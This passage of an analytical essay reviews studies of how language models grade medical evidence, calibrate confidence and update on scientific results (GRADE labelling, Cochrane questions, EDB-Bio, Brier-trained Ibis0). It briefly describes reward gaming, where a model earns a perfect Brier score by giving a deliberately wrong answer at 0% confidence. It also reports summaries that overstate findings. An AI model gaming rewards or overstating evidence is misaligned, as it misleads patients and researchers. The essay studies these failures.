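About 96% of the graded claims (19,870 of 20,611) came from Trialstreamer, an automatically updated database of randomised trials. Software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this probability and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Most trials scored well, so a fixed cut-off would have put nearly all of them in one grade.

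This is much narrower than GRADE, covering one trial instead of a body of evidence and one domain instead of five. The labels are also relative, so if researchers had run every trial in the database more carefully and the order had stayed the same, every label would have stayed the same too.

One of the study's sample claims, that polished surfaces were rougher than glazed ones but not significantly so, is labelled "very low". Neither a person nor a model could tell which quarter of the database the trial belongs to from that sentence, or even from the trial report, without the other trials' scores. Counting words may work better than judgement because software produces the scores from the text of trial reports, so certain words probably go with certain scores.

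The other 741 graded claims have different problems. Some come from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which gives a service a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh labels the D claims "very low", the same label used for services with insufficient evidence, which confuses good evidence against a service with a lack of evidence about it.

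Another 395 claims are the reversals of medical practice mentioned earlier. Tayebi Arasteh labels them "high" and "false", reasoning that each claim states the old belief. But the example that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full describes the later trial, which found that lockable boxes for pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka (293 cases per 100,000 people with the boxes, 318 without). The example ends by calling this a reversal. Its text is true, and a model that took it as evidence against the boxes would have understood it correctly.

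These claims also raise the classifier's AUROC. The 71.8% is an average over the four grades, so "high" counts for a quarter of it, although only 2.5% of the test claims have that grade. None of the "high" claims came from Trialstreamer, and most were about six times as long as the claims that did, so they must have been easy to spot. Within a single source, the median AUROC was only 59.9%.

### Truth and grade as directions

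A classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and claims further along it get higher predicted grades. Tayebi Arasteh asked whether the directions for evidence grade and truth were the same. On a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated by design, the two directions were at right angles, and the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance (50.4%).

This fits the distinction between strong evidence and truth, but it is weak evidence that models represent the two separately. Nearly all the "low" claims in that set came from a database of trial findings written to one template, and the "high" claims came from recommendations and reversals. The classifier separated the two grades almost perfectly (99.9%), presumably from differences between the sources. Since each grade had equal numbers of true and false claims, a direction that only separates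 sources would also fail to predict truth.

The right angle means little by itself. Models with about 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 activations per word in each layer, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle.

The result shows only that small and medium-sized open models gave grades that did not match these labels when they were given only a claim and had to answer in a word or two. Tayebi Arasteh tested no leading closed model and accepts that other prompts might do better. By comparison, GPT-4.1 matched NICE's grades 69% of the time when it was given the studies. A fairer test of recall would take outcomes from Cochrane reviews, state the threshold, and compare the models' answers with the published GRADE ratings.

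### Drawing conclusions from supplied studies

The models in the 2025 experiment by Polzak and colleagues did have the studies, but they had to draw conclusions from them rather than grade the evidence. The researchers turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as whether a device fitted through a catheter prevents more strokes than drug treatment. For each question, a model read the studies behind the finding and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion.

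The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, gave the reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 gave it 60.4% of the time. Every model did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". This mistake is serious because showing that two treatments work equally well takes good evidence, and a patient who believes they do may reasonably pick the cheaper one.

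None of the models correctly answered a question about a school trial that compared daily covid tests with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been exposed. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because test results for staff were missing from about a fifth of the schools and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also used the result for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

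On another question that every model missed, DeepSeek V3 concluded that methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease, because fatigue fell significantly in patients on the drug but not significantly in those on placebo. These results do not show that the two groups differed, and the review found no difference.

The models were sometimes more cautious than the reviewers. Two trials had tested drains for preventing fluid-filled cysts after surgery. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", citing the conflict between their results, but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no significant difference. The model's answer looks defensible. Polzak and colleagues recorded "no significant difference" in a review as "no difference", although a result can also be non-significant because there is too little data. Some of the confusion between the two answers may therefore come from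 the reference standard.

Polzak and colleagues also found that models did worse on questions with less certain evidence, which they interpret as a lack of scepticism. That is probably part of the reason, but "uncertain effect" answers are most common where the evidence is weakest, so a model that often gets this answer wrong will do worse there whatever the cause. For about two thirds of the articles, the models also had only the abstract, which seldom contains enough detail to judge a trial's risk of bias.

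Another of their results is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when all the studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and on 41% when none did. But DeepSeek V3 had also classified which studies agreed, by answering the question from each study alone. For a question with a single study, the model was therefore doing nearly the same task twice.

When the prompt required the models to give each study's design and level of evidence, their accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. But the models also had to summarise each article and answer from the summaries, so they may have lost details they needed.

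### Summaries and claims that go too far

A model's wording can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about a specific group into claims about people in general, past tense into present tense, or findings into recommendations. For example, a summary might change "the drug reduced deaths among the participants" to "the drug reduces deaths".

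DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in a model's summary of a medical article as in an expert's summary of the same article (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies seems to have multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by about 1.9. Setting the temperature, which controls the output's randomness, to zero cut the odds by 76%. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. The newest of these models are from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

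Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader conclusions were justified. GRADE's phrases for high and moderate certainty, "improves" and "likely improves", are in the present tense, so a summary that used them correctly could count as an overgeneralisation. The 73% is therefore not a rate of unsupported claims. But GRADE's wording does not justify the present tense in a summary of one small trial, where it makes it harder for readers to tell how far the result applies.

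James, Xiao and colleagues (*RIGOURATE*, 2026) tried to measure directly how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models scored each claim against evidence from the rest of the paper, from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the paper's peer reviews. Two people rated 30 of the claims, and the models' scores agreed with theirs fairly well (0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement).

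James and colleagues tested how well other models could predict the average scores. Their measure of agreement is 1 when the scores are identical and falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The best models without special training reached 0.493. Training raised one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.323 to 0.578. Because the average scores also came from models, this mainly shows that a small model can learn to imitate a panel of other models. The human check covered 30 claims, which is too few to show much more.

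In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence from one paper fixed and changed only the wording of a claim. The trained model gave 0.85 to a version that claimed to "formally prove" the result and 0.1 to one that said the observations "suggest" a more modest conclusion. This order makes sense because the paper contained experiments but no proof. But a model could produce the same order by reacting only to the words "prove" and "suggest." A harder test would weaken the evidence while keeping the wording the same.

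### Confidence in the answer

Researchers have studied models' confidence in their answers much more than the evidence grades models state, and the 2026 results for small models are poor. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the models' internal probabilities for the answers they chose. On four easier tests, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the internal probabilities, so the inflation was worst on the hardest test.

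Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar problem in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% of the answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 55.4% for separating right answers from wrong ones, while a linear classifier on its activations reached 80.5%. This gap is better evidence of an unstated signal than the gap for evidence grades, because the labels for trivia answers are not in doubt. Training can make the stated confidence reflect some of this signal, as the next section describes.

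The answer format can also affect how often a model overstates its certainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box, but it could also be in the red one. In cases like the second, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know" and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

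The 80% may exaggerate the problem. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first giving an answer. A score of 5 could mean high confidence that the pencil was in the blue box, or high confidence that nobody could tell. A bare "95% confident" in a reply about a drug is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also found 20 features, or patterns of activation, that seem to produce expressions of doubt. Boosting them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in words and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know". It had almost no effect on the model's numerical scores, correcting only 1 of 241 overconfident ones.

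If better training made every stated probability perfectly calibrated, the models in Tayebi Arasteh's study would have given their grades about a 22% chance of being correct. This would be a useful warning, but the grades would be no better.

Readers also could not work out the grade from the probability that a treatment works. Suppose trials support 50 treatments with moderate certainty, and nobody has tested another 50, but each of those closely resembles a treatment that works. If 80% of the treatments in each group work, a model that gives all 100 a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't show which treatments anyone has tested. Better discrimination would not help, because a model with perfect discrimination and calibration would give 100% to every treatment that works, tested or not.

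### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could combine the two tests proposed earlier, changing the studies and disguising the drug's name. They would write four versions of a summary of trials on preventing heart attacks. All four would report the same pooled result, 20 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients with an interval from 34 to 3 fewer, and use the same threshold, any benefit at all. In two versions, the result would come from a few large, well-run trials. In the other two, it would come from many small trials that the drug's maker paid for and in which treatment assignments were poorly concealed. Reviewers using GRADE would probably lower the rating of these two versions by one level for risk of bias and one for suspected publication bias.

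| Drug name | Trials | Grade under GRADE | Model that follows the evidence | Model that follows familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Sound | High | High | High |
| Well known | Flawed | Low | Low | High |
| Invented | Sound | High | High | Low |
| Invented | Flawed | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers would also ask the model whether patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks in these trials, and how confident it is in its answer. The answer is yes in all four versions, so the model's confidence should stay close to 100% while the grade changes. If the grade and the confidence always move together, the model is probably not distinguishing between them.

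Real models would probably fall between the two patterns in the table. With many such sets, researchers could calculate the average drop in grade when the trials are flawed, which should be two levels, and when the drug's name is invented, which should be zero. A model with drops of 1.5 and 0.5 levels would be using the evidence but also grading well-known drugs higher than these trials justified.

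Models can rely too heavily on single words, as GPT-4.1 did with "sealed", so the summaries should convey flaws through numbers and descriptions as well as telltale words. They should also be the same length. Researchers should check how familiar the model is with each drug by asking about it without providing any studies. They should also include some well-known drugs that don't work, since otherwise familiarity would still correlate with good evidence.

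Whether tone changes a model's grade needs a separate test. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) pairs trial abstracts containing spin, which overstates a treatment's benefits, with versions rewritten to remove it. Both versions describe the same trial, so they should get the same grade. In one example, 42.2% of patients benefited from the new treatment and 36.1% from the comparison, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26).

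With the four-version design, a panel would only have to agree on how much the grade should change. That is probably easier than agreeing on each grade, because a strict rater and a lenient one may start from different grades but lower them by the same amount for the same flaw.

The closest existing study, *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses coin tosses instead of trials. It gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. It then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. If half of the first 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the next 16 are heads, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 55%. If there were only 8 earlier tosses, again half heads, the same 16 new tosses should raise it to about 65%. The estimate starts at 50% in both cases, so the size of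 the rise shows how much weight the model gives the earlier tosses.

Li and colleagues express this as a number of tosses:

weight = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a measures how strongly the final estimate depends on the share of heads in the old evidence, and S measures how strongly it depends on the share of heads in the new tosses. For an ideal reasoner, the weight equals the number of old tosses.

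When the models saw 64 tosses written out one by one, they gave them a weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model, all short of the correct 64. When they saw only a summary of the counts, which is the same evidence, the weight ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. A reviewer who treated trials this way would give the same grade to two small studies and a dozen large ones.

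When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Its answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so writing out the counts only helps if the model reads the evidence correctly. Similarly, a model grading medical evidence may rely less on its general impression of the drug if it first has to list the number of trials, their flaws and the confidence interval.

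Li and colleagues mainly varied the amount of evidence and its form. In one condition, they also varied the stated reliability of a source that reported the chance of heads. They did not vary the quality of the tosses or ask for grades, and a coin has no reputation that could mislead a model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which the next section covers, uses scientific evidence but has models give probabilities instead of grades. Nobody appears to have published the four-version experiment with medical trials and GRADE ratings. With 100 sets of four summaries, each graded twice, it would need only 800 answers from a model. Most of the work would be in writing the summaries and having a panel confirm how much each flaw should lower the grade.

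## How models change their estimates as results come in

Li and colleagues judged how models weigh evidence by how far new coin tosses moved the models' estimates. Researchers can do the same with real scientific results if they later learn which claims held up. They can then define the strength of a result as how far it should change the odds that a claim is true. This measure is a number, whereas GRADE assigns a level, and researchers can check the number without asking a panel.

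### Measuring an update in decibans

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A new result multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of this factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

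starting log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

Good was Alan Turing's statistical assistant in wartime code-breaking. As Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls, Turing named the unit the "ban" after Banbury, the town that printed the sheets on which the code-breakers recorded their evidence. A deciban is a tenth of a ban:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(final odds / starting odds)

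One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. I. J. Good thought this was about the smallest change in the strength of evidence that people can sense directly.

Suppose a model reads a result and raises its estimate from 50% to 80%. Its odds go from 1 to 4, an update of 6 decibans. If the result justified only half that update, or 3 decibans, the odds should have doubled to 2, which is an estimate of 67%.

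The change in percentage points would be a poor measure of the strength of evidence. Good points out that the same 25-point rise can take very different amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 75% takes less than 5 decibans, while going from 75% to 100% takes infinitely strong evidence, and a probability of 90% can't rise by 25 points at all.

Weights are also easy to add. Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015) gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. He died in his bed (4.3 decibans), his father had died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). The total is about 12 decibans above even odds, or a probability of 94%.

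Adding weights in decibans works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. A second article about the same trial, for example, adds almost nothing to the first. A weight in decibans is negative when a result counts against the claim, unlike Keynes's weight, which can only grow.

### The EDB-Bio experiment

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues applied this measure to biology. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 others for testing them, split equally among three areas:

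- Drugs: whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells.
- Gene dependency: whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene in order to grow.
- Genetic variants: whether a variant in people's DNA goes with a higher or lower level of some trait.

For each hypothesis, the researchers withhold the result of the one experiment that tests it directly. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some relevant and some not, and states the probability that the withheld result supports the hypothesis.

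One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. A model that the researchers had trained received seven results. In two of them, the same drug had raised the gene's activity in other cancer cells, and the other five were inconclusive. The model estimated a 20% probability that the hypothesis was true. In the experiment held back from the model, the drug raised the gene's activity, so the hypothesis was wrong.

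To measure the effect of single results, Igoe and colleagues took 256 test hypotheses from each area and asked the model about each one 17 times, starting with no results and adding one each time. The change between consecutive answers, in decibans, is the weight the model gave to the added result.

### Fair rankings, poor probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are supported, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

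Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than always answering 50%. Their stated probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, although other studies often use that word for probabilities that are too close to 50%.

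A model can rank hypotheses usefully and still get a worse Brier score than a constant answer would. Suppose it gives half the hypotheses a probability of 10%, and 30% of these are supported. It gives the other half 40%, and 70% of these are supported. Its AUROC is 0.70, but its Brier score is 0.275, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. If it kept the same ranking but gave probabilities of 30% and 70%, its Brier score would be 0.21.

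The models' low estimates are understandable. In the source data, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene dependency measurements are positive. The researchers selected hypotheses so that half would be supported, but the standard prompts did not mention this. A model that starts from 9% instead of 50% will make every estimate 10 decibans too low, even if it interprets each result perfectly.

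The results for the three areas fit this explanation. Opus 5's average error was 33 points for drugs and 31 for gene dependency, but only 8 for genetic variants, where the source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Its Brier score for variants was 0.202, which beats the constant answer. But starting points can't fully explain the errors, because telling models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made the rankings worse.

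### Estimates that are too low and move too far

A model can be underconfident overall and still overreact to each new result, because one error is in the level of its estimates and the other is in how much they change. In this invented example it makes both errors:

| | Model's estimate | Share of such hypotheses that are supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 20% | 50% |
| After a favourable result | 50% | 67% |
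| After an unfavourable result | 6% | 33% |

All three estimates are too low. But the model moves by 6 decibans in either direction when the outcomes justify only 3.

Igoe and colleagues looked for overreaction by comparing hypotheses that had similar initial estimates from a model but whose estimates then changed by different amounts. If the changes are the right size, hypotheses whose estimates rose by 6 decibans should have odds of being supported that are 6 decibans higher than those whose estimates hardly changed. The researchers summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the changes are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. The slope in the table above is 0.5.

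Every model the researchers tested had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first, so its changes in estimates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained, and the confidence interval for that slope includes 1. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell in between.

The low slopes probably exaggerate the problem, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. Most models' answers vary randomly, and the researchers took only one answer at each step. If a model answers 30% and then 40% by chance, the change counts as an update of almost 2 decibans. But noise can't explain all of the overreaction, because one trained version always gives the same answer to the same question, and its slope was still only 0.41.

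The slope of 0.89 also excludes the steps at which the model's estimate did not change, which were 68% of all steps. It therefore shows that the model changed its estimate by about the right amount when it changed it at all, but not whether the model was right to leave it unchanged at the other steps.

Opus 5 made large changes to its estimates, but all 16 results together moved them only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, which is like going from 50% to 58%.

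### Which results moved the models most

On average, every model raised its estimates after favourable results and lowered them after unfavourable ones, and most changed their estimates little after inconclusive ones. Igoe and colleagues also had biologists rank the kinds of evidence by relevance, to see whether the more relevant kinds changed the models' estimates more.

For gene dependency, the models largely followed the biologists' order. For drugs, judged by that order, they all gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism. All except the trained versions gave too much weight to summaries of how strongly the drug affected genes overall in the target cells. Opus 5 relied on these summaries more than on some specific measurements. For genetic variants, the models gave too much weight to links between the same variant and other traits, and too little to links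 between the same trait and other variants in the same gene.

Some of these are probably not mistakes. A drug that affects many genes in a cell line is more likely to affect any particular one, so the summary deserves some weight. The "same mechanism" label can also be very loose. One of the belumosudil results came from the malaria drug artesunate, which the benchmark labels as having the same mechanism because the data list both drugs as an "inhibitor/antagonist", even though the same data give them different targets. A model that ignored the artesunate result would have been right but would have scored worse. Igoe and colleagues accept that the biologists' order may be wrong in some of these cases.

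A relevant experiment can also have an inconclusive result, which should hardly move an estimate. In the drug area, 88% of the results were inconclusive. This may partly explain why the correlation between relevance and the size of updates was only 0.18 to 0.37 even for the trained model that followed the ranking most closely.

### Order and conflict

The same results should lead to the same estimate, whatever order they arrive in. Good advises people who weigh evidence to imagine that it had arrived in a different order. Igoe and colleagues tested models by placing one strong, favourable result at different positions among ten, with the other nine unchanged.

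The order of the results had small effects. The trained version with the best Brier score was the most affected, and its estimate was 1 deciban higher (about 6 percentage points near 50%) when the strong result came first. Opus 5's estimate was about a quarter of a deciban lower in that order, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect. Reasoning before answering reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and its trained counterpart.

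Some models had more trouble with conflicting results. The researchers took a favourable result and made a copy with the direction of the effect reversed. If the original alone raises a model's estimate by 5 decibans and the copy alone lowers it by 3, the two together should raise it by 2. On average, GPT-5.6-Sol missed the sum of its two separate changes by 0.3 decibans, Opus 5 by 1.6, and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.5. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because getting opposite results from two otherwise identical experiments is a reason to doubt both.

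### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe, and strictly proper if they can get it in no other way. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a claim has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected penalty is:

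p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and that term is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training a model on that rule would teach it to exaggerate.

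### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter model, and called them Ibis0. They used the Brier score to reward two versions, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. They trained the third, a classifier that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it out, with a logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper like the Brier score.

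The last column of the table shows the Brier score after a correction that shifts and stretches all of a model's log-odds in an area by the same rule. The researchers fitted the correction on half of the hypotheses and applied it to the other half.

| | Brier score | AUROC | Average error of stated probabilities (points) | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | |
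| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 31 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 26 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 24 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 3 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 3 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.171 |

Training clearly worked, but the comparison with Opus 5 overstates Ibis0's advantage. Ibis0 could learn during training that half of the hypotheses are supported, while Opus 5 didn't have that information. A correction that gives Opus 5 the same information removes about 70% of Ibis0's lead.

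The classifier's remaining lead doesn't come entirely from weighing evidence either. For genetic variants, its average probability for the right answer was already 73% before it was given any results, and all 16 results added only 5 percentage points. Some of this head start may be leakage, because the held-back result for 53% of the test hypotheses in this area appears as evidence in the training data, but removing those hypotheses changed the scores very little. Igoe and colleagues attribute the head start to closely linked variants, which tend to be inherited together and so carry nearly the same signal.

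In the drug area, a small conventional program trained only on the numbers in the results, without drug or gene names, had a Brier score of 0.221. The classifier scored 0.206, and Opus 5 scored 0.223 after the correction. So the models gained little from knowing what the drugs and genes were.

The researchers trained classifiers on two areas and tested them on the third to see what carries over to a new area. These classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in ranking. Their Brier score on genetic variants was 0.299, again worse than always answering 50%.

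Igoe and colleagues mention that even the calibration may have carried over only because all three areas have the same balance of supported and unsupported hypotheses. A model that learns to centre its estimates on 50% in two areas will be well centred in the third. That model would probably be far too optimistic about drug measurements as they normally occur, where only 9% are positive. Testing the trained models on an unbalanced set would settle this.

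Better probabilities can also help researchers choose which experiment to do next. One program used Ibis0 to calculate which experiment's result would reduce uncertainty most. Its first experiment gave about 2.5 times as much information as the first one chosen by the best model that picked directly. But the researchers measured information by the classifier's own uncertainty, which the program was designed to reduce. The program was only slightly better than Opus 5 when measured by how quickly the estimate approached the truth. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick an experiment directly.

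### The same idea in question answering

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train models' confidence in their answers. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Ibis0 did not have this problem, because a model can't change the result of a held-back experiment.

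Damani and colleagues therefore added a reward for being right:

reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest probability. The logarithmic rule would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. If the model's best answer had a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward under that rule would be about −0.23 for answering honestly and 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer.

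They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. When they rewarded only right answers, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 points, and the confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points and the AUROC was 0.69, while accuracy barely changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0%).

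On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Unlike with Ibis0, the ability to rank carried over to new material. This may be because signs of an unreliable answer, such as a missing fact or a guess in the reasoning, look similar in every subject, whereas ranking hypotheses about genes takes knowledge of genes. A gap of 21 points is still large, and a reader who took the stated confidence literally would often be misled.

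Reasoning about uncertainty also helped this model, reducing the gap on HotpotQA from 9 points to 3. But among the Ibis0 models, the version that reasoned first did slightly worse than the one that answered immediately.

### Compared with GRADE

The main advantage of measuring updates is that researchers can score them against outcomes, whereas studies of GRADE usually score a model against a panel's ratings. Ibis0 learned from 96,000 experimental results without anyone having to grade the evidence for them.

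But this needs many claims with known answers. A laboratory can measure thousands of combinations of drugs and genes, while a stroke-prevention trial may take years to produce one answer. Gartlehner's team had only 160 documents for testing whether GRADE predicts which estimates hold up.

Even in EDB-Bio, the "known answer" is whether a single experiment passed a threshold. About two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses in the drug area, and about 85% in the other two areas, had an inconclusive result rather than an opposite one, so some of them may be true. A model that scores well has therefore partly learned to predict whether an experiment will be sensitive enough to detect an effect, whereas a GRADE rating is about the effect itself.

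An update in decibans also doesn't show why the evidence is strong or weak. Starting from even odds, the stroke drug trials discussed earlier provide about 20 decibans in favour of a reduction above 0.5 points, but only about 5 after the larger allowance for possible bias. A reader who sees only "5 decibans" can't tell whether the trials were small, contradictory or badly run, and so can't decide whether to pay for a larger trial or ask the researchers about missing patients. GRADE reviewers, by contrast, have to write down which fault made them lower the rating.

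EDB-Bio barely tests whether models notice such faults, because its results contain little that would reveal a risk of bias. They are structured summaries that list details such as the drug, the cells, the size of the effect and its statistical significance, and they mainly test how models handle indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency. Igoe and colleagues suggest adding notes on a study's methods, missing details or conflicts of interest. A tester could then measure how many decibans a model subtracts when told that a quarter of the patients dropped out, and check against later trials whether the reduction was too large or too small.

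It is also unclear how well the training results generalise, because all the Ibis0 models come from Qwen3 at a single size. The researchers queried Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in July and August 2026, and newer models may start from better estimates or react less. A fair test would use hypotheses in their natural proportions, or at least state the proportion in the prompt, so that a sensible starting estimate does not count as a failure to weigh the evidence.

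## What human disagreement implies for oversight

A team that wants a model to rate trials can usually compare its ratings only with those of people, who often disagree, whereas biologists can check a model's estimates against experiments. Some researchers conclude that a model may replace a human rater if it agrees with the raters as often as they agree with each other. Others conclude from low agreement that models are unfit for the work. An agreement rate alone can't support either conclusion.

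### The argument from equal agreement

The case for replacing a rater has four steps:

1. Two people who rate the same evidence agree at a known rate.
2. The model agrees with a person at least that often.
3. A rater who agrees with people as often as they agree with one another is about as accurate as they are.
4. A rater as accurate as a person can take a person's place.

Rose and colleagues cite earlier estimates of human agreement on risk-of-bias ratings that range from 16% to 81%. A model that agrees with people on half of all trials is therefore well above the lowest estimate and far below the highest. Comparing the model's agreement rate with a human rate is fair only if the people and the model rated the same trials with the same tool and documents, and if the people were as skilled as the rater the model would replace.

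Whether equal agreement means equal accuracy depends on whether the raters' errors are independent. Suppose the only possible ratings are "sound" and "flawed", every trial has one right answer, and each person is right 80% of the time. With independent errors, two people are both right on 64% of trials (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. A perfect model agrees with a person only when the person is right, which is 80% of the time. For a model that is right with probability a:

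agreement with one person = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

A model that reaches 68% is therefore right 80% of the time, as the argument assumes, and one that reaches 74% is right 90% of the time.

But people and models read the same trial reports, and the same phrases can mislead both. If they share errors, the sum changes:

agreement = 100% − person's errors − model's errors + 2 × shared errors

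In this table, the person misjudges 20 of 100 trials.

| Second rater | Trials it gets wrong | Errors shared with the person | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, independent errors | 20 | 4 | 68% |
| Perfect model | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model that shares most of the person's errors | 20 | 16 | 92% |
| Worse model that shares all of them | 30 | 20 | 90% |

The least accurate rater in the table agrees with the person more often than the perfect model does. If a developer removed the 16 shared errors from the model in the third row, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 96%, but its agreement would fall from 92% to 76%.

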